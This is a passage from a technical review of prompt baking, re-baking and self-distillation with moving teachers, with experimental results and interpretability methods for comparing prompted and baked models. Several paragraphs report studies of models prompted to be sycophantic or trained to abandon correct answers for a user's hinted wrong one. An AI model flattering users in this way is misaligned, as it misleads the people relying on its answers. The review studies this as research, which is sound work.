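Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, looked for an exact and lasting replacement for the prompt in models with simplified attention that leaves out the softmax. They found no general way to build the prompt into the existing attention weights, though it may be possible in special cases. They succeeded by adding bias terms to the attention layers, which changes the model's design.

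With ordinary attention, one can look for the weight change that comes closest on average. Dherin and colleagues choose the matrix that minimises the total squared error over a sample of tokens. The example below applies this method to three tokens, again with W as the identity. The prompt adds (0, 1) to two of them and leaves the third alone. The best single patch has rows (0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3). The last three columns show how much the second number in the output rises above its unprompted value.

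| Token's a | Original, prompted | Patched, no prompt | Patched, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Without the prompt, the patch gives all three tokens the average effect. This is too weak for the first two, and it changes the third, which the prompt would have left alone. Putting the prompt back gives the first two tokens twice the original effect, even though the patch alone gave them only two-thirds of it. The third token is still changed when it should not be.

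Dherin and colleagues tried the averaged patch on a one-layer transformer trained on regression problems, with samples of up to 100 tokens. As the sample grew, the error on new tokens approached the error on the tokens in the sample. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) then applied the idea to the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in *Transmuting prompts into weights*. They averaged the changes d over many tokens to get one vector, and used least squares to get one matrix. At each layer in turn, they compared the original model, given the instruction, with the patched model, run without it. The matrix is a sum of many rank-one patches, so its rank is usually much higher than one.

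| Task | Original model with the instruction | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three one-digit numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translating Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Naming capitals and countries | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up a value in a new 8-entry dictionary | 100% | 99% |
| Looking up a value in a new 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |

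Ten or fewer examples were enough to compute the patches for the arithmetic, translation and geography tasks. The arithmetic scores are the best of ten training steps on a 20-problem test, which makes a perfect score easier to reach. The translation scores measure how close an answer is in meaning to the right one, not how often it matches exactly. On capitals and countries, the patched model scored more than 30 points lower than the prompted model, although Mazzawi and colleagues describe the translation and geography results as highly comparable to prompting.

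The patch also worked well for an instruction to rewrite toxic comments politely. The comments had a toxicity score of 90.5%. The score fell to 6.7% when the original model rewrote them with the instruction, and to 6.2% when the patched model rewrote them without it. The patched model's rewrites kept slightly less of the comments' meaning.

The dictionary results depended heavily on the wording of the questions. With different wording from the questions used to build the patch, accuracy fell from 100% to 83% for a 4-entry dictionary and from 91% to 43% for a 32-entry one. Averaging probably causes some of the trouble with facts. An instruction to translate or be polite changes many tokens in a similar way, so one average change can reproduce most of its effect, but a dictionary has to change the output differently for each entry. Baked models also matched the prompted model more closely on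 instructions than on news.

Mazzawi and colleagues do not report testing the patched model with the instruction put back in the prompt. The averaged vector closely resembles the steering vectors that Bigelow and colleagues combined with worked examples, since both come from differences between average activations. The effects of steering and worked examples added together, so putting the instruction back is likely to amplify the behavior somewhat, although the steering experiments changed activations, not weight matrices.

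### Patches and trained adapters

Prompt baking doesn't have to produce weights that resemble these patches. The patches reproduce the prompted model's vector at the end of every layer, but the baking loss compares only the final next-token distributions. Many different weight changes can produce the same distribution. Goldwaser and colleagues put the whole context into the last few layers with little loss of accuracy, although using only the last layer caused numerical problems. So a close match at the output doesn't show which layers an adapter has changed or what it does there.

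There is some evidence from very small models that fine-tuning produces a change similar to the patch. Dherin and colleagues took a one-layer transformer trained on regression problems and fine-tuned its feed-forward weights on the examples they would otherwise have put in the prompt. The error fell much as it did with the prompt, and the fine-tuned change pointed in nearly the same direction as the patch. But they trained on correct answers, while prompt baking trains on a prompted model's outputs. They also show that the successive patches for a growing prompt can be written as steps of gradient descent. As they acknowledge, any series of added changes can be written this way, so this isn't evidence that a model trains itself on its prompt.

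LoRA initialization is another reason to expect differences. In the product BA, A usually starts with random numbers, and its rows determine which inputs the adapter responds to, as the vector w does in the general patch formula. Part of an adapter's response to the returning prompt may therefore depend on its random start. Adapters can also change the attention matrices, in which case the returning prompt no longer supplies the same d.

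Even for an exact patch, the factor applies to the numbers that enter the feed-forward block's non-linear step, which commonly replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a number is −1 without the prompt and −0.2 with it. The step outputs zero both times, so the prompt has no effect there. If re-prompting doubles the change, the number becomes 0.6 and the effect appears for the first time. But if the prompt lowers a number from 0.5 to 0, doubling the change lowers it to −0.5. The output is still zero, so the effect looks saturated.

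The calculation no longer holds exactly in deeper layers. When the prompt is put back, its tokens also pass through the changed weights, so from the second layer on, attention draws on activations that occurred in neither the original model with the prompt nor the patched model without it. Each later layer's patch was built for different inputs, so an effect that doubled in the first layer could grow further, shrink or disappear before it reaches the next-token probabilities.

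## Baking the same prompt repeatedly

If a prompt still has some effect on a baked model, a developer can bake that remaining effect in too, by running the whole procedure again with the same prompt. Bhargava and colleagues call this re-baking. If B(θ, u) stands for the weights that result from baking prompt u into weights θ, and θ^i for the weights after i rounds, the next round gives

θ^(i+1) = B(θ^i, u)

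In the first round, the teacher is the original model with the prompt, and in the second it is the baked model with the prompt (the re-prompted model). If the second round works well, the new model behaves without the prompt as the re-prompted model did with it. Each later round repeats the re-prompting test and trains the model to reproduce the result without the prompt. Askell and colleagues suggested iterating context distillation in 2021.

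### Prompt pursuit

A round can be of any length. Bhargava and colleagues take the limit in which each round lasts a single training step, and call it prompt pursuit. The loss is

L = D( P_θ̄(· | u) ‖ P_θ(·) )

Both sides use the current weights θ. The bar means that the update treats the teacher's weights as constants, so each step moves the unprompted model towards the prompted one. After each step, the teacher takes on the new weights too, so its output changes.

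With a frozen teacher, the student has a fixed target. *iSDFT* (2026), which analyses a related method, notes that on any given text the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly. In prompt pursuit, the teacher and student have the same weights and differ only in whether they see the prompt, so the loss reaches zero only when the prompt makes no difference to the output.

A zero loss doesn't mean that the behaviour has reached its strongest form, because the loss would also be zero if training had made the model ignore the prompt. Training can also stall before the loss reaches zero if the adapter is too small to make the remaining change or the updates from different questions cancel out.

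### From round to round

In the running example, the original model gives "gloomy" a probability of 0.2 and the prompt multiplies the odds by 6. Suppose baking matches its teacher perfectly in every round. If the prompt multiplies the odds by 6 every time, the probability goes from 0.2 to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.98, and keeps approaching 1. If the model saturates after the first round, the probability stays at 0.6.

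The geometry of exact patches shows what can happen in other cases. Suppose that training changes only the last matrix, W, and consider one position in the text. Let f be the vector that reaches W without the prompt and f + d the vector that reaches it with the prompt, so that the prompt adds Wd to the logits. The student only ever supplies f, so every training step adds to W a column multiplied by the row fᵀ. If these steps raise the student's log-odds by m, they also change the prompt's contribution by rm, where

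r = f·d / |f|²

This is the ratio that decided the re-prompting result for an exact patch. If the prompt originally contributed c, it now contributes c + rm. When r is negative, the contribution reaches zero at m = −c/r and training stops. When r is zero or positive, it never does. With c = 1.79, as in the running example, re-baking gives these probabilities of "gloomy" without the prompt:

| r | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Limit |
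|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.999 | above 0.999 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.997 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| −1.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

In the bottom row, putting the prompt back weakens the behaviour, so the second round reduces it. Pursuit takes small steps, so it would climb to 0.45 and stop, leaving the behaviour weaker than ordinary baking does. In the row for −0.5, the prompt moves the log-odds half of the remaining distance to a fixed level each time. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses a fixed anchor in its simplified model of a moving teacher, where the anchor represents the behaviour that a worked example encourages.

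In a real model, f and d vary from position to position and training also changes earlier layers, so different parts of the same answer could follow different rows.

The loss can fall even when the prompt's effect on the odds stays the same. In the row for r = 0, the divergence between teacher and student at the start of each round is 0.38, 0.23, 0.05 and 0.01 nats, although the prompt multiplies the odds by 6 every time. The slope of the loss, which is the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities, shrinks from 0.4 to 0.015. Pursuit would therefore slow down without ever stopping. If each step moves the log-odds in proportion to this slope, once the probability is close to 1, every further 0.69 of log-odds takes as many steps as all the training before it. A researcher who watched only the loss or only the probability would probably conclude that the model had saturated.

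### The gains reported in 2024

Bhargava and colleagues report that pursuit raised accuracy on instruction-following tasks by 15 to 40% over the original model with its prompt. They call these results preliminary, and it isn't clear whether the figures are percentage points or relative gains. Either way, they are much larger than the 1.4-point gain from re-prompting once on school maths problems. Pursued models also kept their personas almost constant through long conversations, and showed them more strongly.

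They interpret these gains, like those from re-prompting, as movement along a meaningful direction in weight space. In pursuit, however, the target keeps moving ahead of the model. They add that this direction matched what human-designed scores measure on many tasks, and conclude that the model "inherently understands how to extrapolate" the behaviour a prompt implies.

The accuracy figures don't require this explanation. A model that reverses the user's words 60% of the time with its prompt can reach 90% by doing so more reliably, as in the second round of the r = 0 row. The persona results are better evidence, because a persona can become more extreme as well as more reliable. Comparing the weight changes from successive rounds to see whether they point the same way could test the claim about weight space directly, but Bhargava and colleagues report only behavioural scores.

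### Teachers that follow at a distance

Researchers have since tried many teachers that lie between a frozen one and pursuit. The usual method moves the teacher a small part of the way towards the student after each step:

θ*_(i+1) = (1 − α) θ*_i + α θ_(i+1)

Here θ* stands for the teacher's weights, θ for the student's, and α for the coupling rate. The teacher stays frozen when α = 0, as in ordinary prompt baking, and copies the student after every step when α = 1, as in pursuit. For values in between, the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's past weights and lag behind the current ones by roughly 1/α steps.

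In most of these studies, the teacher reads a worked answer to each problem instead of the one fixed prompt used in prompt baking. New problems don't come with worked answers, so nobody would re-prompt the finished model this way. But the training loop is the same, so these studies still show what happens when a teacher keeps its context while its weights change.

Their findings conflict. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, compared all three arrangements, with the student writing the training text. A frozen teacher trained stably but gave worse results, which they attribute to the teacher not reflecting what the student had learned. A teacher identical to the current student made training diverge. They think small random changes in token probabilities fed back through the student's own text and grew. A teacher whose weights were a moving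 average of the student's gave the best results.

The review of earlier work in *Disentangling Self-Distillation* describes two more studies. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, found that a slow-moving teacher (α = 0.01) did better than a frozen one and that a fully synchronised teacher diverged. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that a frozen teacher did better than one with α = 0.05.

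### A sweep of coupling rates

*Disentangling Self-Distillation*, by Luis Zuin and colleagues at Huawei, set out to explain these disagreements with 1,200 training runs. They used two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral 3 3B, and five tasks:

- writing calls to software tools
- multiple-choice chemistry questions
- working out coordinates on a grid from directions such as "two cells north"
- the same grid problems with every direction secretly rotated by 90 degrees
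- arithmetic in base 9, without telling the model that the numbers are in base 9

For each task and model, they tried five coupling rates (0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25), both orders of the KL divergence, training text written by the teacher or by the student, three learning rates and two random seeds. They tested the student without the worked answers and measured how much its average score on five general benchmarks changed.

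The table shows how many points of accuracy a moving teacher added over a frozen one. Each figure is the median of 12 pairs of settings that differ only in the coupling rate.

| Task | Model | α = 0.02 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Qwen | 2.5 | −2.4 | −18.8 | −51.7 |
| Tool calls | Ministral | 3.4 | 5.8 | 4.0 | −16.3 |
| Chemistry | Qwen | 4.3 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
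| Chemistry | Ministral | 4.6 | 5.8 | 3.0 | −42.4 |
| Grid | Qwen | 5.8 | 10.4 | 21.9 | 11.9 |
| Grid | Ministral | 21.7 | 14.9 | −6.4 | −20.3 |
| Rotated grid | Qwen | 1.9 | 7.5 | 17.1 | 10.7 |
| Rotated grid | Ministral | 4.8 | 20.6 | 15.1 | 5.0 |
| Base-9 arithmetic | Qwen | 3.9 | 9.0 | 18.4 | 21.6 |
| Base-9 arithmetic | Ministral | 1.5 | 7.6 | 8.1 | −8.6 |

In most rows, the gain rises with α and then falls, and the peak depends on the task and the model. The fall is steeper in the setting closest to prompt baking, where the teacher writes the text and its distribution is the first argument of the divergence. In this setting, at their highest learning rate, Qwen's accuracy on all five tasks was no better at α = 0.25 than before training. Their fastest rate is well short of pursuit, which they did not test.

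A moving teacher can add a lot of accuracy with little loss in a model's other abilities, as it did for Qwen on base-9 arithmetic when the student's distribution came first in the divergence. Qwen solved 13.5% of these problems before training. A frozen teacher raised this by about 7 points, and a moving teacher with α = 0.10 raised it by about 49. The moving teacher added 42.0 points more than the frozen one and lowered the average score on the general benchmarks by only 0.6 points. With two new random seeds, the added accuracy was 43.3 points and the benchmark loss was the same.

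Zuin and colleagues conclude that either a frozen or a moving teacher can be better, depending on where a study's rate falls relative to the peak for its task. But in their own table, a moving teacher beat a frozen one in nine of the ten rows at α = 0.05, the rate Kim and colleagues used, so the disagreement probably comes as much from the task and the context as from the rate. When Zuin and colleagues gave the teacher written feedback on the student's answers instead of a worked answer, a frozen teacher did best on chemistry.

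### Evidence that the context kept adding

The base-9 task also shows whether the moving teacher took the behaviour beyond what the original model did with its context. The relevant measure is the share of calculations written in base 9, not counting any that are correct in both bases or in neither. The original model, with a worked base-9 solution to the same problem in front of it, wrote 18% of its calculations in base 9. These are the shares for students of Qwen without the solution:

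| Coupling rate | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations in base 9 | 7% | 20% | 89% | 97% | 100% |

With a frozen teacher, the student used base 9 less than the original model with its context, as expected. With a moving teacher, it used base 9 far more than the original, whose rate of 18% left plenty of room for an increase. Because the student learned only from the teacher, later versions of the teacher must have used base 9 much more than the original did when given the same kind of solution. This is probably the clearest example in these experiments of amplification over many small rounds.

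The effect disappeared when the teacher was given only the final answer. With that context, the original model wrote none of its calculations in base 9, and repeated training can't strengthen a behaviour that the context doesn't produce.

The column for α = 0.25 shows that amplifying a behaviour doesn't always help. Every calculation the measure counted was in base 9, yet accuracy with these settings was no better than before training. The measure leaves out calculations that are wrong in both bases, so a model can score 100% on it while getting most of its arithmetic wrong.

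On the two tasks that contradict what the models had learned, training on text written by the teacher gave a median of 8 points more accuracy than training on text written by the student. On the grid problems, Zuin and colleagues traced this to the context having less influence on text that already contradicts it. When Qwen had read a worked answer in the rotated convention, it gave the next correct move a probability of 0.39 if it had written the earlier moves itself, but 0.15 if those moves followed the ordinary convention, as a student's would.

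### A small model of a moving teacher

Zuin and colleagues also built a toy model that generates four-token answers from a vocabulary of eight tokens. Each partial answer has a fixed vector, and a single trainable matrix turns that vector into token probabilities. The context adds a second fixed vector, which only the teacher receives. This is close to the one-matrix calculation above with f and d fixed, except that many partial answers share one matrix.

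They could set the context's strength, κ, exactly. The original teacher's probabilities are a mixture of the target behaviour's, with weight κ, and the original student's, with weight 1 − κ. The gain again rose and then fell with α. As κ increased from 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.9, the best α dropped from 0.005 to 0.0025 and 0.000625, and a moving teacher improved less on a frozen one. Moving the teacher helps little when the context already takes it most of the way to the target. With enough random noise added to the context vector, a frozen teacher was best at every strength.

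They also scored the teacher with its context at the end of training, which is close to a re-prompting test. The teacher's score below is its similarity to the target, where 1 is a perfect match, for κ = 0.6:

| Coupling rate | Student's gain without context (points) | Teacher's score with context |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.1 | 0.755 |
| 0.0025 | 28.8 | 0.830 |
| 0.02 | 10.5 | 0.527 |

At the best rate, the moved teacher with the context was closer to the target than the original teacher with the context. At the faster rate, the teacher with its context was further away than a frozen one. The score falls whether the teacher overshoots the target or drifts in another direction, so it doesn't distinguish between these failures. Each score is also based on the partial answers that the student in that run tended to write, so the three teachers were not scored on quite the same text.

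Over the 200 steps of this experiment, a rate of 0.0025 replaces only about 40% of the teacher's original weights. When Zuin and colleagues halved the number of steps, the best rate doubled, and when they doubled the steps, it halved, so the teacher had moved by the same proportion at the end of each run. They caution against treating this as a general law, but it suggests that a safe rate for a short run may be too fast for a long one.

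### Why fast teachers fail

Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, came closest to re-baking in separate rounds. They trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions, copying the student into the teacher every M steps and keeping the teacher frozen in between. M = 50 corresponds to rounds of 50 steps, and M = 1 to pursuit.

| Teacher | Accuracy after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Copied every step | stopped at step 16 |
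| Copied every 2 steps | 0.225 |
| Copied every 10 steps | 0.669 |
| Copied every 50 steps | 0.755 |
| Moving average, α = 0.04 | 0.713 |
| Frozen | 0.697 |

When the teacher was replaced with a copy of the student at every step, the student's answers passed 8,000 tokens by step 10 and reached almost 17,000 by step 14. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the loss of an independent reference, since a teacher identical to the student cannot correct the student when it drifts.

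Their formula gives the teacher feedback on the student's answer as extra context, although Zuin and colleagues classify the teacher as having no feedback. Without feedback, a teacher copied from the student at every step would match it exactly, and the distillation loss would be zero. If the teacher did receive feedback, that context was the only difference between the two, as in pursuit.

In that case, the runaway answers may be amplification too. A context has side effects, and pursuit trains them in along with the intended behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their students sometimes began answers with phrases like "Based on the text...", a habit the teacher had picked up from its context. Suppose a context raises the probability of such a habit from 0.01 to 0.10. If each round adds the same amount in log-odds, a second round takes it to 0.55 and a third to 0.93. With a frozen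 teacher, the probability would stop at 0.10. A context that made answers slightly longer could likewise lengthen them further with each round.

Long rounds were not safe either. When Guo and colleagues extended training to 300 steps, the model with M = 50 collapsed at step 189, in its fourth round, and ended with an accuracy of zero. They blame the fixed schedule, which can copy the student into the teacher just when the student is drifting. Their remedy waits a minimum number of steps, then copies the student only if its recent rewards have improved and its longest answers are not too long compared with the average. It copied the student three times in 300 steps and reached a final accuracy of 0.806, against 0.713 for the moving average. These checks detect a student that is getting worse, but they do not measure how much the context still changes the teacher's output, so they can't show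 whether another round has anything left to train in.

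## Looking for shared pathways inside the model

Behavioural tests measure only the end of the computation. A researcher who can read a model's activations can instead follow the effects of the prompt and the adapter from layer to layer and see where they coincide. This takes four runs on the same text. At a given layer and token, they yield four vectors: h₀ for the original model without the prompt, h_P for the original with the prompt, h_B for the baked model without it, and h_PB for the baked model with it. Subtracting h₀ from the others gives three changes:

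- P = h_P − h₀, made by the prompt
- B = h_B − h₀, made by baking
- C = h_PB − h₀, made by both together

All four runs must process the same answer, or the vectors will differ partly because the words differ. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measures P by having the prompted model write an answer and then processing that answer with and without the prompt. The teacher's answers in prompt baking would serve the same purpose.

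A limited search found no study that made these measurements on a prompt-baked model with its prompt put back. Researchers have measured some of the changes in related settings, and their results show what each measurement can reveal.

### Comparing directions

If the prompt and the adapter act through the same activations, P and B should point the same way. Cosine similarity measures this:

cos(P, B) = P·B / (|P| |B|)

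Cosine similarity can be used to compare the change the prompt makes to the model's activations with the change baking makes. It is 1 when the two changes have the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A researcher would compute it for each layer and token on questions that were not in the training data. High values from the layer where the prompt first has an effect onward would suggest a largely shared pathway. Low values in the middle layers and high values near the end would suggest separate pathways that meet late.

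Successful baking guarantees high similarity between the baked and prompted models at the last layer, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from that layer's vector. If the probabilities match, the two vectors must be nearly the same, at least in the directions that affect the output. Only comparisons at earlier layers can show whether the two models use the same pathways.

The comparison also has to be made token by token, because an adapter that shifted every token equally could have the same average effect as the prompt while working quite differently. When Heyman and Vandeputte prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the prompt strongly changed the activations at some tokens of the answer and barely changed them at others. They saw the same pattern for other traits and models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for measurements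 on a question's tokens, where averaging picks up information spread through the text but can dilute the signal, while the last token often holds what matters most for the next word.

Heyman and Vandeputte also separate the total change that has built up by a given layer from the change that layer makes itself. To isolate the layer's own change, they feed it the activations from the prompted run, but replace those of the prompt's tokens with activations from an unprompted run. Without this separation, a change made in layer 5 could pass up through layer 20 and look like a contribution from layer 20.

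A positive cosine between P and B may have nothing to do with the particular prompt. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured how fine-tuning for each of 24 traits shifted the activations of Qwen3-8B-Base on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairwise cosines were positive, from 0.09 to 0.84, even between traits with opposite behaviours. About half of each shift's length lay along a single direction common to all of them. Two shifts that share a component half their length and are otherwise unrelated have a cosine of 0.25. Prompts may also have general effects, so the control is to bake an unrelated prompt into another copy of the model and measure how much closer P is to B than to the change made by the unrelated prompt's adapter.

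*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested how much of the effect of fine-tuning a single direction can reproduce. It studied models that abandon a correct multiple-choice answer when the user hints at a wrong one, for example by writing "I think the answer is B". The researchers took the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model and those of its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, at one early layer, and added it to the base model. The base model then gave the hinted answer on 87% of 120 questions, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. But without hints it answered 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model, so the direction reproduced one behaviour but left out much of what fine-tuning had done.

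A prompt's effect may not be a single direction. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave three language models and three vision-language models the same items with two different questions, such as what a text is about and what emotion it expresses. They then looked for a map from the activations under one question to those under the other. The simplest map adds the same vector to every item, and more flexible ones rotate and rescale the activations, mix their dimensions with an arbitrary matrix, or apply a small neural network. Adding a vector, rotating and uniformly rescaling explained much of the change. But when they substituted the mapped activations into one layer at the last token, only the maps with an arbitrary matrix arranged the items nearly as the second question does, and the models' behaviour improved to match.

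A stricter comparison could therefore fit such a map to the original model with and without the prompt, then check how well it predicts the baked model's activations on new questions. A map fitted to an unrelated prompt would be the control.

### Comparing whole layers

Many studies compare layers with centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X and Y be tables of activations for the same tokens in two conditions, with one row per token and with each column's average subtracted. Then

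CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. CKA is 1 when the tokens are arranged in the same way relative to one another, and lower when the arrangement changes.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, used it to measure how deeply system prompts alter a model. They tested 20 system prompts on 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 100 questions, and counted the layers in which CKA with the unprompted run fell below 0.95. These are the averages for the 14 smaller models:

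| Kind of system prompt | Layers changed |
|---|---|
| Persona, such as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Output format | 44.5% |
| Subject area | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal instruction | 4.9% |

A persona such as "always sad" would be better for studying pathways than a safety instruction, because it changes more layers in which the prompt and the adapter could differ.

Matching CKA results in a prompted and a baked model would still be weak evidence of a shared pathway. Usama and Chang found that safety prompts and a prompt telling the model it had no restrictions produced nearly identical profiles across layers, with an average correlation of 0.997, and concluded that the two kinds of instruction use near-identical pathways. But the profiles measure how much each layer changes, not the direction of the change, so instructions that push the same activations in opposite ways could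 also have identical profiles.

CKA also cannot detect a fixed vector added to every token. It subtracts each column's average, so the score stays at exactly 1. An adapter that worked like a steering vector could change the model's behaviour without changing CKA in the layer where it acted. Usama and Chang's own results show that CKA leaves information out. A simple classifier could identify which of the five kinds of prompt was in use from the activation changes at any layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%, including layers where CKA had hardly changed.

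Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) used CKA to compare prompting with fine-tuning in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*. They made six versions of each of three base models, specialised in domains such as numbers, space and social life, once by prompting and once by training adapters. Fine-tuning moved the six versions 1.4 to 6.8 times further apart than prompting did, and the difference grew in deeper layers. These ratios compare distances between the versions, not distances from the base model. The adapters also learned from text about each domain, so the training data may explain their larger effect. Baking the six prompts and repeating the measurement would show whether weight changes still move the versions' activations further apart when they have to reproduce the prompts' outputs.

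### Removing the prompt's direction

Two changes can point the same way without the behaviour depending on that direction. Directional ablation tests whether it does:

1. Average P over many questions at one layer, and divide by its length to get a unit vector v.
2. Run the baked model without its prompt. At that layer and every later one, replace each activation h with h − (h·v − m)v, where m is the average value of h₀·v at that layer. This returns the component along v to its level in the unprompted original and leaves the rest of the vector alone.
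3. Measure how much the baked behaviour falls.

Removing v from the prompted original as well is an essential check. If this doesn't weaken the behaviour, the prompt does not depend on v, and the result for the baked model is uninformative. Removing a random direction shows how much damage removing any direction does. If removing v weakens the behaviour to a similar degree in both models, both rely on v. If it weakens the behaviour only in the prompted model, the baked model produces the behaviour through a different pathway.

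Experiments on persona vectors come closest to this test. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that stands for a trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes finding one by having the model write text after a prompt that elicits a trait, such as being evil, and after one that suppresses it, then taking the difference between the average activations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) recounts a 2025 study in which vectors found by prompting predicted the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning. Subtracting the vector suppressed the unwanted behaviour, and adding it produced the behaviour. A trait acquired in training can therefore depend on the same direction as one elicited by a prompt. However, the fine-tuning used narrow tasks, not the outputs of a prompted model.

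*Where is the Mind?* also points out that fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector b to the activations. If b is a multiple of v, fine-tuning is the same as steering. If the restored prompt also adds a multiple of v, it could then amplify the behaviour along that direction, as when two inputs feed a shared unit that isn't yet saturated.

Ablation can mislead in either direction. If the prompt's effect spreads over many directions, as the results of Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest, the baked behaviour may survive the removal of v because the adapter uses the others. Or v may represent sadness in general, in which case removing it would weaken any sad answer, whatever caused it. A useful check is to ask the original model for a sad poem and see whether removing v spoils that too. If it does, the prompt and the adapter may share only the ability to express sadness, and may trigger it through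 different mechanisms upstream.

Repeating the ablation at different depths helps locate where the two pathways meet. Each ablation covers only a few layers, because removing v from every later layer would also catch any late convergence. If removing v in the middle layers weakens only the prompted model, while removing it near the output weakens both models, the pathways probably start separately and join late.

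### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching replaces some of the activations in one run with the matching activations from another. In the baked model, a researcher could replace one attention head's output with that head's output in the original model without the prompt, and measure how much the behaviour weakens. Repeating this for every head, in both the baked model and the prompted original, ranks the heads by importance in each. The researcher then takes the most important heads in the prompted original and replaces their outputs all at once in the baked model. If this removes most of the baked behaviour, and replacing random heads does not, the two pathways share those heads.

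In a similar experiment, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. In chat format, the model then began switching to wrong answers that the user had hinted at. Replacing the outputs of eight attention heads that they had identified in a different fine-tuned model undid 54 to 73% of the switches, while replacing those of random heads undid at most 3%. The base model also switched more often when eight ordinary dialogue turns came before the question, and patching six heads from the same circuit undid about half of the switches that the turns caused.

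Training and context therefore relied on much of the same machinery. But the user's hint is present in both cases, and these heads help carry its influence to the answer, so the result does not show that training and context activated the heads in the same way. Also, unlike in prompt baking, the training examples did not come from the dialogue turns.

The same study shows why the location of weight changes is a poor guide to the pathway. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into a fine-tuned model, and its tendency to follow hints barely changed. But the base model followed hints more when they copied the fine-tuned model's early layers into it. Training seems to have changed the heads' inputs more than the heads themselves. An adapter's largest weight changes could likewise be far from the components that carry the behaviour.

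Identical activations at one head can also come from different sources. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove that changing the activation of one existing token can give a head exactly the same output as adding a prompt token. The proof assumes that the other activations stay fixed and that some activation direction changes how much attention a token receives without changing the content it passes on.

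For example, suppose a head gives a total weight of 2 to tokens with content 0, and a weight of 1 to a token with content 1. Its output is the weighted average, 1/3. Adding a prompt token with weight 1 and content 5 raises this to 6/4 = 1.5. Baking can produce the same output without the prompt by changing the content-1 token's weight to 2 and its content to 3, which also gives 6/4 = 1.5. Putting the prompt token back then raises the output to (6 + 5)/5 = 2.2. This is more than prompting or baking produces alone, but less than the 2.67 that exact addition would give, because the head averages over its inputs. This calculation is not in Zhu and Zhu's paper, but it shows that amplification can occur within a single head even when prompting and baking give that head the same output.

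Patching one token also leaves the prompt in place, so if a researcher copies an unprompted activation into a prompted run at the last token of the question, later layers can still attend to the prompt. Cheng and Kriegeskorte note the same limit in their experiments, where everything around the replaced activation still came from the run with the other question. Fully removing the prompt's effect requires replacing activations in several layers or blocking attention to the prompt's tokens.

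Whole layers can be patched too. Usama and Chang took the five layers whose activations a system prompt changed most and replaced those activations with ones from an unprompted run. They then did the same for the five layers it changed least. In 16 of 17 models, patching the most-changed layers had a larger effect on how much code the answers contained. The test used only ten coding questions per model, and it identifies layers that matter when the model is prompted. Running it on a baked model would show whether the same layers matter there.

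Attention patterns, which record how much each token draws from each other token, can be swapped between two models that read the same text. Gupta and colleagues did this with models from successive stages of training, one of which followed hints more strongly. Giving either model the other's attention patterns in six middle layers moved its response to hints 61 to 73% of the way to the other's level. A similar swap could be used to study re-prompting, because the original and baked models both read the prompt. If the baked model responds more strongly to its prompt when it uses the original's attention patterns, training has probably taught it to attend less to the prompt. Saturation would then reflect reduced attention rather than a shared pathway that is already at its limit.

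### Measuring the combined change

The most direct way to measure re-prompting is to compare C with P + B. In the simple cases below, the prompt alone changes an activation by P = (3, 0).

| B, from baking | C, from both | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (6, 0) | One direction, with headroom |
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | One direction, with no further change |
| (0, 3) | (3, 3) | Two directions that combine |
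| (0, 3) | (0, 3) | Two directions, with the prompt's effect suppressed |

The behaviour could be amplified in the first and third cases, and saturated in the other two. Outputs alone would not distinguish the cases within each pair, but the activations do. The difference C − P − B is an interaction, like the one for log-odds, but it is a vector and can be measured at every layer.

Even if the vectors add exactly in a middle layer, their effects may not add at the output. Later layers may rescale the vector or reach a limit, and two separate directions may feed into the same later component. The four vectors therefore need to be compared across many layers, with behaviour measured in the same runs.

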